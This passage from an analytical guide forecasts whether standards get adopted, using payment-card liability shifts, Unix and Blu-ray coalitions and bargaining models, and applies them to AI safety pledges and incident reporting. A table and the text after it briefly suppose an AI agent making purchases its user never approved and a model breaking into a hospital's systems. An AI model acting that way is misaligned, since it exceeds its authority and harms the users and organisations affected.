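But almost everyone had little to gain from the software. American law already limited a credit card holder's loss from fraud to $50, so shoppers would have installed it mainly to save other people money. Banks could usually charge online fraud back to merchants, so they had little reason to want it either. Merchants bore the losses and might have benefited, but only if their customers had the software. A shop that required it would have turned away most of its customers, whereas with SSL they only had to type in a card number.

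Visa and Mastercard might have forced merchants and customers to adopt SET by refusing card numbers sent over SSL, at the risk of stunting online shopping just as it began to grow. They didn't, and SET was largely abandoned within a few years. Endorsement by the two most powerful actors in the system had little effect because they left everyone else's costs and losses unchanged.

### 3-D Secure and the checkout problem

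Visa's next attempt, 3-D Secure, required no software on the shopper's computer. During an online purchase, the shop sends the shopper to a page run by the card issuer, which asks for a password or a one-time code. Shoppers know the system by brand names such as Verified by Visa. Under the networks' liability rule, the issuer would generally bear the fraud if a shop used 3-D Secure. This rule offered to relieve shops of a loss they already had, rather than threatening them with a new one as the chip rule did.

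Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson, two security researchers at Cambridge, criticised the design of 3-D Secure in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* (2010). The password box often appeared inside the shop's own page, with no visible web address, so shoppers couldn't tell whether they were typing into their bank's form or a criminal's. Some banks asked people to register in the middle of a purchase by entering personal details, which trained them to hand such details to any box that popped up. Banks could also use the password to blame customers for fraud. Yet the system had hundreds of millions of accounts, while better-designed ways of proving identity online had few users. Murdoch and Anderson attributed this to 3-D Secure's economics, which worked for banks and merchants, though not for customers.

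The same liability rule achieved little in the United States, where only about 3 percent of merchants used a method based on 3-D Secure in 2013. The extra step at checkout made some shoppers abandon their purchases. Let f be the share of online sales a shop loses to fraud, m its profit margin, and a the share of sales it loses to abandoned purchases. If 3-D Secure removes all fraud losses, the shop gains only when f > a × m.

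In the year to September 2014, merchants in Hayashi and colleagues' sample lost 14.17 basis points of their remote sales to fraud. At that rate, a shop with $1 million in such sales would lose $1,417. If the shop earns 20 cents on each dollar of sales and 3-D Secure drives away 1 percent of them, it loses $2,000, which is more than it would save even if 3-D Secure stopped all the fraud. 3-D Secure would be worth adopting only if it drove away less than about 0.7 percent of sales, or one in 141.

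The EU's second Payment Services Directive changed this calculation by requiring "strong customer authentication" for most online payments, meaning at least two of something the customer knows, something they have and something they are. The rules applied from September 2019, though regulators gave online shops until the end of 2020 to comply. 3-D Secure, which by then had a new version that worked better on phones, became the usual way for card payments to meet the requirement. Because competing European shops had the same extra step, shoppers who disliked it had less reason to abandon a purchase.

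The directive also shifts liability. A merchant or payment provider that fails to accept strong authentication must compensate the customer's bank for the resulting loss. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found in their *2024 Report on Payment Fraud* that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the law may not apply. Payments abroad are also riskier for other reasons, so the law doesn't account for the whole difference.

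### PCI DSS and compliance by contract

The networks used a more direct method to protect stored card data. In 2004 the main card brands combined their security programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS. It has twelve broad requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent over public networks and restricting who can see them. No general law made merchants adopt it. The networks imposed it on the merchants' banks, which put it in their contracts with merchants. A network could fine a bank for a merchant's failure to comply, and the bank would usually pass the fine on to the merchant.

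A merchant that refused the standard could lose the right to take cards, so merchants everywhere adopted it, at least on paper. The largest merchants need a yearly assessment, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire. In 2006 Visa announced fines for large merchants that missed its deadlines and payments to banks whose merchants met them. By the end of 2007 Visa reported that more than three quarters of the largest American merchants had shown they complied.

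Firms found it harder to stay compliant. Verizon, whose assessors check firms against the standard, reported in its *Payment Security Report* that 11.1 percent of the organisations in its data were fully compliant at an interim check in 2012. The share rose to 55.4 percent in 2016 and fell to 27.9 percent in 2019. The samples were not random, and a firm that missed a single requirement counted as failing, so many of the others probably met most of the requirements. Still, a forecaster who relied on the yearly certificates would have got a much higher figure for full compliance.

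The American retailer Target passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013. Within three months, thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it. In the terms used earlier, nearly everyone had announced PCI DSS and many large merchants had it verified once a year, but fewer practised it in full every day.

The cost calculation for data security has a different weakness from the one for chip cards, because the shop owner has to guess how likely a loss is. A shop that kept swiping cards saw chargebacks every month, while a shop with poor data security may see no loss for years and then suffer a breach that threatens the business. Its owner can easily persuade themselves that the probability of a breach is close to zero.

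### When a liability shift works

Measurable losses helped chip cards get adopted more than any other factor. Each fraudulent payment had an amount, a date and a cardholder who complained. The payment record showed whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal had read it, so nobody needed to argue about whether the merchant had taken reasonable care. Merchants could compare their total chargebacks with the price of a chip terminal.

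Who writes the rule also matters. The networks had contracts reaching both sides of every payment, and all four shifted liability on the same day. If only Discover had done so, most shops could have ignored it, because Discover handled a small share of their sales. Several rule-makers can act as one only if they coordinate, and the merchants sued the networks for coordinating.

Finally, the party facing the loss must have no easy alternative. A shop could hardly stop taking Visa and Mastercard, and large retailers' attempt to build their own payment app failed. With SET, everyone could use SSL instead. American shoppers who disliked 3-D Secure could buy from another website, except in markets where the law covered nearly all websites.

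A liability shift can still be unfair or useless if the people who bear the loss are unable to adopt the standard. Shops that had done what the card networks wanted still bore losses while they waited in the certification queue. The standard must also reduce the loss, or shifting liability will only change who pays for it. Chips cut merchants' losses on in-person payments almost to nothing, but a liability rule for a safety test that misses most accidents would give companies a reason to buy the test while doing little to protect anyone else.

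### Do AI harms meet these conditions?

"AI harm" covers cases that differ as much as a stolen card and a data breach do, so each needs its own answer.

| Harm | Can someone measure the loss? | Who could write one rule? | How easy is it to avoid the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent buys something its user never approved | Yes: the purchase has a price and a date | The card networks | Hard for a seller that needs card payments |
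| A model damages a business customer's computer systems | Mostly: there are repair bills, but the cause may be unclear | The customer, in its own contract | Easy if other customers ask for less |
| A chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice | Partly: the injury is visible, but the person might have acted the same way without the advice | Courts and legislatures, each in its own territory | Hard for a company that wants to stay in a large market |
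| Someone uses a model to help plan a mass attack | Only after a disaster, and the loss may exceed what any company can pay | A national government, within its borders | Easy for an attacker who can download a model and run it privately |

The first row of the table is close to the card system, and the card networks are already writing payment rules for AI agents. The comparison gets weaker further down the table. When a shop swiped a chip card, the record showed which party had the worse technology. But if a model breaks into a hospital's computer system, the developer might blame the company that gave the model access, and that company might blame the hospital's old software. A court could spend years deciding whether the developer's testing was good enough.

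The law can make it easier for claimants to prove their case. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A court may presume that a product was defective or caused the damage if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. But the directive only compensates individuals, for things like injury and damaged property, so it would not cover the hospital's own repair bill.

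Even with perfect proof, liability may not give a developer enough reason to prevent the largest harms. Suppose outside testing costs a developer $20 million a year and removes a 1 in 500 chance each year of an accident causing $50 billion in damage. The expected saving to society is $100 million a year, so the testing is well worth doing. But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion, its own expected saving is only $10 million, and it does better financially by skipping the test. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Liability doesn't deter it from risking losses beyond what it can pay, which is one reason some people propose compulsory AI insurance. For harms of this kind, a forecaster should give more weight to direct legal requirements than to liability.

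Incident reporting falls between these extremes. A developer that stays silent about a serious incident avoids the cost and legal risk of publishing, and loses something only if someone finds out. A large customer could change this incentive with a contract clause requiring a developer that learns of an intrusion and does not tell the customer within a fixed number of days to pay for all the damage that follows.

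Such a clause would suit a liability shift fairly well, because a court can check the dates of discovery and notice, and the hospital can add up its repair bills. The weak point is that a developer with plenty of other buyers can refuse to sign unless several large customers ask for the same terms. Even if hospitals won the clause, it would secure only the private warning that most customers want. A forecaster who heard that they had won it should therefore raise the odds of private reporting a good deal and the odds of publication only slightly.

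## Predicting which coalitions will form

The method's fifth step is to predict which actors will form a coalition and whether they will have reason to stay in it. For example, a hospital that wants AI developers to pay for intrusions they hide needs other large customers to insist on the same terms. Customers who share that aim may still fail to act together, because each would rather leave the difficult negotiation to the others.

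A good starting point is the model in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances* (Axelrod, Mitchell and colleagues, 1995). It was built for compatibility standards and needs adapting for safety standards, but an analyst can do the calculations by hand.

### A model of choosing sides

Suppose two alliances are promoting rival technical standards and a firm has to pick one. It wants to be on the winning side, which makes a large alliance attractive. But it will also have to compete with its allies once they all sell products built to the same standard, so it would rather not share an alliance with rivals, and least of all with close ones. The firm's score for an alliance is

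U = T − αR − βK

Here T is the combined size of the other members, R is the combined size of all the members that compete with the firm, and K is the combined size of its close rivals. The weights α and β set how heavily the firm penalizes rivals. A close rival counts in both R and K, so the firm penalizes it twice.

The model's predictions depend heavily on the weights. With both at 1, a new member of size 10 adds 10 to the score if it is not a rival, nothing if it is a distant rival, and −10 if it is a close one. With both at 0.25, the same three members add 10, 7.5 and 5. Because even a close rival then raises the score, the model tends to predict a single alliance that includes everybody.

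An arrangement is stable if no firm could raise its score by switching sides on its own. To find the stable arrangements, Axelrod and colleagues borrow the idea of energy from physics. Multiply each firm's score by its size s, add up the results and reverse the sign:

E = −(s₁U₁ + s₂U₂ + … + sₙUₙ)

If a firm of size s switches and gains g, then E falls by 2sg. Half of the fall comes from the firm's own score and half from the scores of its old and new partners. (This requires rivalry to be mutual, so if Sun is a close rival of Apollo, Apollo must be a close rival of Sun.) Every switch that benefits the firm making it therefore lowers E. Because the number of arrangements is finite, the switching must eventually stop at a local minimum, where no single switch would lower E further. A ball rolling over hilly ground similarly settles in a nearby dip, which may not be the deepest one.

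### The Unix alliances of 1988

Unix is an operating system that AT&T developed and licensed to computer makers. The makers altered it so much that software written for one version often would not run on another. In 1987 AT&T and Sun Microsystems agreed to merge their versions. Other manufacturers feared that Sun would get a head start, and in 1988 several of them set up the Open Software Foundation to produce a different Unix. AT&T's allies responded by forming Unix International.

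Axelrod and colleagues applied their model to nine firms: AT&T, Sun, Prime, IBM, DEC, Hewlett-Packard (HP), Apollo, Intergraph and Silicon Graphics. There are 256 ways to divide nine firms between two camps. The researchers treated general computer makers such as IBM and DEC as close rivals of one another, and did the same for workstation specialists such as Sun and Apollo.

All nine firms competed to some extent, so T and R are equal for every firm. With both weights at 1, they cancel out, and a firm's score is minus the combined size of the close rivals in its camp. IBM scores −29.5 in a camp with AT&T, Sun and Prime, where nearly all of the close rivals' combined size is AT&T's. It scores −33.25 in the other camp, where its close rivals are DEC and HP. The model therefore predicts that IBM will side with AT&T, but IBM in fact helped to found the Open Software Foundation, on the other side.

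In the model, two of the 256 possible outcomes were stable. One of them placed eight of the nine firms, all but IBM, in the right camp. Those eight made up 97 percent of the firms' total size. Axelrod and colleagues estimate the probability of doing as well by chance at 2 percent when success is measured by size and 6 percent when it is measured by the number of firms.

The other stable outcome placed Sun with DEC and HP, facing AT&T, IBM and the remaining workstation firms. There are two stable outcomes because, at these weights, only close rivals affect a firm's score. The general computer makers split into two camps, as do the workstation specialists, and the camps can pair up in either of two ways. The model can't predict which pairing will happen. The early deal between AT&T and Sun settled it, and a forecaster who missed that deal could easily have chosen the wrong outcome.

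This result is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the researchers already knew the outcome when they chose the firms and decided which were close rivals. Their figure for AT&T's size was also very uncertain. AT&T mattered mostly because it owned Unix, and market share does not capture that, so they asked four experts to estimate its size and got answers from 8 to 50.

That range is wide enough to change the prediction. IBM's two scores are only 3.75 apart, so if AT&T's size had been 4 points higher, IBM would have preferred the other camp and the model would have been right about all nine firms. If AT&T's size had been 8, DEC and HP would probably have separated, because the smaller of the two would have found AT&T a less threatening ally than the larger one. Anyone using the model should rerun it with the highest and lowest plausible sizes for each large actor.

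The model also leaves out threats from outside. By 1993 leading firms from both Unix camps were cooperating on common specifications, largely because they all feared Microsoft. The formula would have stayed the same as Microsoft became more dangerous, even though the firms clearly became more willing to work with close rivals. An analyst can represent such a threat by lowering α and β, but has to judge by how much.

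### Blu-ray against HD DVD

The contest over high-definition video discs is a second, rougher test of the model. Nobody appears to have applied the Axelrod formula to the disc makers, but several researchers have studied who joined which side. Sony led the Blu-ray camp and Toshiba led the HD DVD camp. Toshiba gave up on the format in February 2008.

M’Chirgui, Chanel and Calcei (2010), in *Why are some coalitions more successful than others in setting standards?*, traced the allegiances of 261 companies.

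| Type of company | Blu-ray only | HD DVD only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format founders and their competitors | 13 | 2 | 9 |
| Film studios | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Rental chains and retailers | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Others | 96 | 65 | 51 |
| Total | 125 | 70 | 66 |

The larger coalition won, which fits the idea that firms prefer to join large ones. The first row fits less well. With both weights at 1, companies that sold competing players should have split fairly evenly between the camps, but thirteen backed only Blu-ray and two backed only HD DVD. They seem to have cared more about avoiding a long format war than about having to share a standard with rivals, which suggests that β was well below 1. A quarter of the companies also joined both sides, which the model does not allow.

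M'Chirgui and colleagues also ran a statistical test on 132 of the firms. Firms were more likely to be in the Blu-ray camp if they had higher revenue or were in a similar line of business to its other members, although the second pattern reversed over part of the range. Past alliances, patents and research spending made no significant difference. Because all the firms were in the same format war, the test can help explain which firms sided with Blu-ray but not why it won. The researchers also didn't know when many of the firms joined, and some may have chosen Blu-ray because it was already ahead.

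#### How Blu-ray won its allies

*The Paradox of Standard Flexibility* (van den Ende, van de Kaa and colleagues, 2012) gives dates, based on documents and interviews with people from both camps. It suggests that the Blu-ray group grew by rewriting its standard to suit the firms it wanted.

Sony and Philips started the work in 1997. When Panasonic presented a competing format in 2001, they invited it to join and adopted its technology for a second layer, which doubled the disc's capacity. By February 2002 nine large electronics companies had joined, but Toshiba had declined. The computer makers HP and Dell joined in January 2004, after the group agreed to replace Sony's own file format with an open one and to work on removing the disc's plastic cartridge. The studios 20th Century Fox and Walt Disney joined later that year, once the standard included extra copy protection and region coding,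 which stops a disc sold in one part of the world from playing in another.

These concessions had limits, because a change that attracts one ally can drive away another. In 2005 the Blu-ray group refused to replace its menu software with Microsoft's, partly because the studios preferred the existing design. Microsoft and Intel then backed HD DVD exclusively, and HP, which had supported only Blu-ray, began supporting both formats.

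Toshiba took a quicker route by asking the DVD Forum, the existing industry body for DVDs, to adopt its format, and the forum agreed in November 2003. By September 2005 the group promoting HD DVD had 110 companies, but that number overstated the format's strength. Van den Ende and colleagues found this network less committed, because Toshiba had not adapted the format to its members' needs from the start.

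A few film studios decided the contest between Blu-ray and HD DVD. Christ and Slowak (2009), in *Why Blu-ray vs. HD-DVD is not VHS vs. Betamax*, found neither format clearly better for ordinary use. Shoppers had good reason to wait, since new films would soon stop coming out on the losing format. HD DVD lost even though its players were cheaper and reached the shops first. Den Uijl and de Vries (2013), in *Pushing technological progress by strategic manoeuvring*, credit the result to company support throughout the supply chain and to the video game market. Sony had built a Blu-ray player into its PlayStation 3, so people who bought the console for games also got a player.

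Exclusive support was worth far more than shared support. In 2007 Paramount switched from releasing films on both formats to releasing them on HD DVD alone. DreamWorks Animation, which had not yet released any high-definition discs, also chose HD DVD alone, and the two studios were rumoured to have received about $150 million in cash and promotional guarantees for their decisions. In January 2008 Warner Bros. chose Blu-ray alone, which gave Blu-ray four of the six major studios exclusively. Walmart and other retailers followed, and Toshiba abandoned HD DVD the next month. Warner already supported Blu-ray, so its choice would barely have changed a count of supporters.

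### The retailers' payment app

American retailers built a much larger coalition for a payment standard, and it failed. In 2012 Walmart, Target, Best Buy and other chains announced the Merchant Customer Exchange, or MCX. Its members eventually had combined sales of about $1 trillion a year. They planned a phone app called CurrentC, which would take money directly from a shopper's bank account. The app would let retailers avoid card fees and keep control of data on their customers' purchases.

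Apple launched Apple Pay in October 2014, before CurrentC was ready. Apple Pay let people use their existing cards by holding a phone near a contactless reader. MCX members had agreed not to accept competing phone payments for a time, and within a week of the launch the pharmacy chains CVS and Rite Aid switched off the readers that accepted Apple Pay.

The agreement did not last long. Best Buy announced in April 2015 that it would take Apple Pay, and Rite Aid did the same that summer. MCX did not begin a public trial in Columbus, Ohio, until the second half of 2015. Walmart introduced its own app that December. MCX postponed its national launch in May 2016 and ended the trial in June, and JPMorgan Chase later bought the technology.

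Rivalry between members explains part of this. Walmart, Target and Best Buy sold many of the same things, and each valued its own relationship with customers. They all wanted lower card fees, but a shared app was only one way to pursue them. Once Walmart had its own app, it could try to steer people away from cards with high fees without sharing anything with Target.

The larger problem, as with SET, was that shoppers had no reason to use CurrentC. On a $50 credit card purchase, the shop might pay a 2 percent fee and the customer might get 1 percent back. If the customer paid from a bank account instead, the shop would save up to $1, but the customer would lose 50 cents and have to set up an app and open it at the till. The shop could give the customer a 60-cent discount, and both would be better off. MCX planned to offer discounts and loyalty rewards, but it never launched widely enough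 to show whether they would have worked.

Apple's partners had fewer reasons to quarrel because each company supplied something the others lacked. Apple made the phones, the banks issued the cards, and the networks connected them. Many shops were buying contactless readers anyway as they switched to chip cards. Even so, Apple Pay spread slowly at first, and CurrentC's most serious competitor was probably the plastic card, which already worked.

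A forecaster who measured MCX by its members' sales would have expected it to win. Those sales gave the retailers the power to refuse Apple Pay, and Walmart refused it for years. But the coalition had very little power to get people to use CurrentC. A forecaster could make the same mistake with a safety pledge that many famous companies have signed, if the people who would have to carry it out gain nothing by doing so.

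### What changes for safety standards

Whether a developer will sign a safety pledge is a separate yes-or-no question for each pledge, because signing one gives it almost no reason to refuse another. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both signed two in the autumn of 2026. Film studios had more reason to choose a side between Blu-ray and HD DVD, since releasing a title only on Blu-ray meant losing sales to owners of HD DVD players.

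Several safety pledges can also coexist, because most safety rules lack the network effect that made disc buyers and studios converge on one format. A developer may even do better under a weak testing standard than a strict one if the public can't tell them apart.

This changes an old argument about whether an industry should have one standards coalition or several. Van Wegberg (2003), in *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions*, describes a tradeoff between speed and compatibility. A coalition that includes everyone is more likely to produce a single standard but tends to be slow, partly because delegates can stall to protect their employers. Smaller, competing coalitions are usually faster but may produce incompatible standards.

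With safety standards, incompatibility is less of a worry than firms shopping around for the easiest rule. A small group of willing developers could quickly agree on a strict standard by leaving out those who object. However, van Wegberg notes that excluded firms may form their own committee. If its standard is weaker but has an equally impressive name, the strict group may lose members to the new committee.

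#### When a firm wants its rivals inside

In the Axelrod model, a rival is always a less attractive ally than a non-competing firm of the same size. But a firm can want to join a coalition around a safety standard mainly because a rival is in the coalition, since the rule may cost the rival more.

Suppose two developers face a rule on outside testing. The first already does most of what the rule requires, so complying would cost it another $5 million a year, compared with $30 million for the second. If the first wins extra business worth a fifth of its rival's added cost, it gains $6 million and ends up $1 million ahead, even if the tests never prevent an accident. It will therefore support the rule as long as the rule also binds its rival.

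The second developer has the opposite interest and will stay out of a voluntary pact if it can. So a firm that hopes to burden its rivals has reason to want a law or a customer requirement that nobody can avoid. This may be why a developer praises a voluntary pledge but lobbies for a binding version, although it may also sincerely want safer products. Proposing a cheaper way for rivals to comply would help distinguish the two motives, because a firm that mainly wants safety should welcome it.

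#### How large a pact can free-riders leave standing?

Free-riding limits a safety coalition even when everyone would gain from full membership. Cartel theory offers two tests of a coalition's stability. A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. *Introduction to the Non-Cooperative Approach to Coalition Formation* (Daidj, Grazia and Hammoudi, 2010) applies both tests to the standards war between Blu-ray and HD DVD.

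In the building with six flats, each linked smoke alarm costs its owner 100 and gives every household protection worth 30. If three owners fit alarms, each pays 100 for protection worth 90, so a pact of three isn't worthwhile. If four owners fit them, each gets protection worth 120 and comes out 20 ahead.

Suppose these four sign a pact that lapses if anyone leaves. An owner who left would lose the gain of 20, so all four stay. The two owners outside already get 120 for free. If one of them joined, that owner's gain would fall to 50 (150 worth of protection, less the cost of 100), so both stay out. The pact is stable with four members, though all six would be better off in a pact of six than with no alarms.

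The six could instead agree that the whole pact collapses if anyone leaves. Each would then stay, because staying would be worth 80 and leaving would be worth nothing. But the threat is hard to believe. If one owner left, the other five would still gain 50 each by keeping their alarms, so they would probably keep them. Another could then leave for the same reason, which would bring the number back to four.

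Each free-rider here gains 120, while each member gains 20. Everyone would rather be outside a pact of four than in it, so the owners may spend months waiting for somebody else to sign.

These sums assume that all the flats matter equally. AI developers differ much more, and one careless company could cause an accident that damages all their reputations. A pact covering nine out of ten developers may therefore provide much less than 90 percent of the protection.

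### Rules for forecasting a safety coalition

The Axelrod model is still useful when firms really must choose between two rival standards, for example two incompatible ways for AI agents to prove who sent them. For most safety standards an analyst should replace its formula with a simpler sum. For each firm and each pledge, estimate

V = r + h + p − c

where r is what the firm gains by being seen to comply, h is what it gains from the costs the standard puts on its rivals, p is what it would lose if the pact collapsed without it, and c is the cost of doing the work. The firm should comply if V is above zero. In the smoke alarm pact of four, p is 120 and c is 100, which gives the same gain of 20 as before. For a fifth owner p is zero, because the pact survives without them, but they should still count the 30 that their own alarm would bring them.

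Some working rules follow from the cases:

1. Make a separate estimate for each pledge, and for each level of adoption. Signing may cost almost nothing when c is large.
2. Don't use the number of members as a measure of strength. Ask what share of the risky activity they account for, and what each has given up by joining.
3. Treat a rival's membership as a benefit to firms that already meet the standard, and check whether they would still support it if their rivals could comply cheaply.
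4. Remove one member at a time and ask whether the others would carry on. If they would, set p to zero for that member.
5. Look outside the coalition for anyone whose daily cooperation it needs, as MCX needed shoppers.
6. Write down when any exclusive promise or penalty for leaving expires, and expect departures around that date.
7. Give early public deals extra weight, especially between close rivals, because they can decide which of several stable outcomes occurs.
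8. Work out the coalition again whenever the text changes.

The incident-reporting question shows how these rules fit together. In this hypothetical example, the four developers discuss a pact to publish an account of each serious incident within 60 days. One already has a system for this, so its cost is 2. The others each face a cost of 8, mostly from legal risk. Customers can see who publishes, and their trust is worth 3 to each firm that does. The prepared firm also gains 1 for every rival that bears the higher cost. The figures are illustrative.

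All four will probably sign, since signing requires little of them, but only the prepared firm will publish. Publishing has a benefit of 3 for each member, but the burden is 2 for the prepared firm and 8 for each of the others. None of the others can expect its departure to stop the prepared firm from publishing, so p is zero for them. The coalition therefore has four members at the announced level and one at the practised level.

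Suppose a state legislature passes a law that stops claimants from using these accounts as evidence in court, which cuts the other three developers' costs to 2. Each of them now gains 1 by publishing, whatever the rest do, so the pact no longer depends on loyalty. The prepared firm still gains 1. But if the state had instead ordered all four to publish, the prepared firm would have gained 4 and its rivals would each have paid 8. The developer with the best record on incident reporting may well lobby for the order and show little interest in the legal protection.

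## Turning the map into a probability

The method's sixth step is to turn the actor table, the list of blockers and the likely coalitions into a number. A number is better than a word such as "likely", even though the scores are rough. Zeckhauser and co-authors (2017) rounded the percentages in 888,328 forecasts about international politics to match phrases that intelligence analysts commonly use, and found that the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate.

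### Two kinds of average

Suppose five actors are arguing over a standard for testing AI models before release. On its scale, 0 means no shared rule, 30 means developers test their own models and publish a summary, 60 means an outside tester repeats the main tests, and 90 means a regulator must approve the results.

| Actor | Position | Influence | Attention | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 30 | 100 | 90% | 90 |
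| Regulator | 80 | 70 | 90% | 63 |
| Large customers | 60 | 90 | 50% | 45 |
| Insurers | 70 | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| Campaigners | 90 | 20 | 100% | 20 |

To get the weighted mean, multiply each position by the actor's weight, add up the results and divide by the total weight:

(30 × 90 + 80 × 63 + 60 × 45 + 70 × 18 + 90 × 20) ÷ 236 = 57

The weighted median is the position at which the running total of the actors' weights, added from the lowest position to the highest, passes 118, half the total weight of 236. The developers bring the running total to 90 and the customers bring it to 135, so the median is the customers' position, 60.

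The mean suits bargaining in which every actor pulls the text a little towards its own position, while the median suits a contest that the heavier side wins outright. In such a contest, the developers and customers can defeat any rule stricter than 60 by 135 to 101, and the customers and the other three can defeat any weaker rule by 146 to 90.

Suppose the analyst has misjudged the developers' influence. Only the ratios between scores matter, so doubling the developers' scores has the same effect as halving everyone else's.

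| Developers' influence | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|
| Half the original score | 64 | 70 |
| Original score | 57 | 60 |
| One and a half times the original | 53 | 60 |
| Double the original | 50 | 30 |

As the developers' influence score rises, the mean changes gradually, but the median stays at 60 until the score is about 62 percent above its original value. The median then drops 30 points at once, because the developers now outweigh everybody else combined. Two careful coders could easily differ by 62 percent, so it is worth testing each score in turn at the lowest and highest values either could defend. Any remaining research time can then go to the scores that move the result by 30 points, and those that barely move it can stay rough.

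In the incident-reporting table, the weighted mean is 57 and the median is 55. On that scale, 50 means confidential reports to a government and 75 means published accounts, so both averages are closer to confidential reporting. If a hospital incident raised large customers' attention to 70 percent, as in the earlier example, the mean would fall to 55 and the median to 50, so a forecaster should slightly lower the odds of publication.

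### A model in which actors put pressure on each other

Both averages treat actors' positions as fixed, but in real negotiations weak or distracted actors often give way. In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita describes two models of this process, one he introduced in the 1980s and a more elaborate successor.

The older model uses the same three scores. For every pair of actors, the analyst calculates whether actor A would gain by challenging actor B to accept A's position. B resists with probability S, its attention score, and otherwise gives in. If B resists, A wins with probability P, which depends on how much support each side can expect from the other actors.

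Value of challenging = S × [P × win + (1 − P) × loss] + (1 − S) × win

If A leaves B alone, the model assumes an even chance that B stays where it is. If B does move, it moves towards the weighted median, which may help or hurt A.

Value of waiting = ½ × no change + ½ × drift

A challenges B if challenging is worth more than waiting. In a simplified example, the developers are at 30 and the insurers at 70, and the developers value a win at 1, a loss at 0 and no change at 0.5. If the insurers drifted to the median of 60, they would close a quarter of the gap, so the drift would be worth 0.625 to the developers. If each of the five actors backs the side closer to its own position, and backs it more strongly the bigger the difference in distance to the two sides, the developers would win an open fight 42 percent of the time.

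Those are poor odds, but the insurers give the issue only 30 percent of their attention and probably won't fight. Challenging them is worth 0.3 × 0.42 + 0.7, or 0.83, and waiting is worth 0.56. The regulator gives the issue 90 percent of its attention, so the same calculation gives 0.52 for challenging it and 0.60 for waiting. The developers would therefore challenge the insurers but not the regulator. If the insurers gave in completely, the weighted mean would fall from 57 to 54.

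Actors who give way take new positions, and another round of calculations begins. Five actors require 20 calculations per round, because A challenging B is different from B challenging A.

The newer model adds a fourth score, flexibility, which runs from 0 for an actor that refuses any compromise to 100 for one that will accept any deal that ends the argument. The actors don't know whether a rival prefers coercion to compromise, or whether it would fight back if pushed. They start by giving each a 50 percent chance and revise that as they see what the rival does. The predicted outcome is the weighted mean of the credible offers, and the rounds stop when another round would leave the average actor worse off. Bueno de Mesquita describes some of these rules, including the one for stopping, as arbitrary choices that other researchers could vary.

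### Tests on European Union decisions

Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König led a large comparison of such methods, published in 2006 as *The European Union Decides*. It covered 162 disputed issues, which came from 66 legislative proposals according to Junge and Koenig (2007). For each issue, the researchers had estimates of what the EU's members wanted and how much they cared, and they compared each model's prediction with the actual decision. In the chapter that evaluates the results, *Evaluating political decision-making models*, Achen (2009) found that the weighted mean did at least as well as the more complex models.

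Bueno de Mesquita later ran both of his models on the same data. The table shows each method's error in points on a scale of 0 to 100, with every member given equal influence.

| Method | Typical (median) miss, 162 issues | Average miss, 162 issues | Average miss, 37 issues with no earlier EU policy | Average miss, nine issues with flexibility scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 14.4 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 11.8 |
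| Weighted median | 20.0 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 29.4 |
| Older challenge model | 20.5 | 30.2 | 29.4 | 21.5 |
| Newer challenge model | 12.7 | 22.8 | 16.9 | 8.9 |

The older challenge model did worse than an average that can be worked out by hand. Bueno de Mesquita argues that the EU is an unfair test because its members meet repeatedly and trade favours across issues, whereas he designed his models for bargaining in which actors can threaten one another. The newer model did beat the mean on the 37 issues where members had no earlier policy to fall back on, even though he had no flexibility scores and gave every actor a score of 50.

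That is some evidence for his explanation, but he tested his own model on decisions that had already happened, and only nine issues had complete data. Gerald Schneider and two colleagues also reported that a rival bargaining model had an average error of 19.5 points on the full set, lower than any in the table.

Like EU governments, delegates to standards committees often deal with the same people for years, so the weighted mean is a sensible default for predicting their decisions. A pact that rival developers negotiate under threat of a new law may be closer to the kind of bargaining Bueno de Mesquita had in mind. Even then, an analyst should calculate the mean first and have a specific reason for departing from it.

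The size of the errors matters more to a forecaster than which method performed best. Half of the weighted mean's predictions were off by more than 14 points. If the five-actor table were as reliable as the EU data, a prediction of 57 would mean only an even chance of a result between 43 and 71. At 43, outside testers would have no firm role, while at 71 they would repeat the main tests and perhaps do more.

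### From an expected result to a probability

A forecaster should start with a base rate, which is how often something happened in similar cases. IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts* compares this to a doctor examining a pale patient. Before considering the paleness, the doctor should ask how often patients of that age and blood pressure have the feared illness. For a voluntary AI pledge, the forecaster can use the share of Seoul signatories that published a safety framework (twelve of twenty) or the average score on the White House commitments (53 percent).

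Similar past cases can help even when there are too few to calculate a frequency. According to *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, forecasters who compared a conflict with similar past ones in a structured way were right 45 percent of the time, while experts who used no formal method were right about a third of the time. The comparison cases need to be chosen carefully, though, because people write more about spectacular failures like Do Not Track than about pledges that everyone quietly kept or forgot.

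The forecaster then goes through the blockers in order. Suppose a testing standard has to pass four of them. A committee must finish the text, its members must approve it, developers must let outsiders test their models, and the testers must publish their findings. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of passing all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent, so the standard will probably fail even though each step is likely to succeed.

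This multiplication is correct only if each figure is the chance of passing that step given that the standard has passed the ones before it. Success at different steps often has a shared cause. Suppose there is an even chance that governments stay interested in AI testing. If they do, each step has a 95 percent chance, and if they don't, each has a 65 percent chance. The average for each step is still 80 percent, but the chance of passing all four is now about 50 percent, because the successes tend to occur together.

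Passing one step can also make a later one harder. A strict text that barely wins approval may meet more resistance afterwards, while developers will find it easier to comply with a text that the committee got approved by removing everything difficult. The list of steps should leave out minor formalities, because a forecaster can make any proposal look unlikely by adding steps. Ten steps at 90 percent each give a combined probability of only 35 percent.

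The expected result also needs checking against the vetoes. If the developers in the five-actor example have a veto and the status quo is 10, they will reject anything above 50, so the predicted 57 could not pass.

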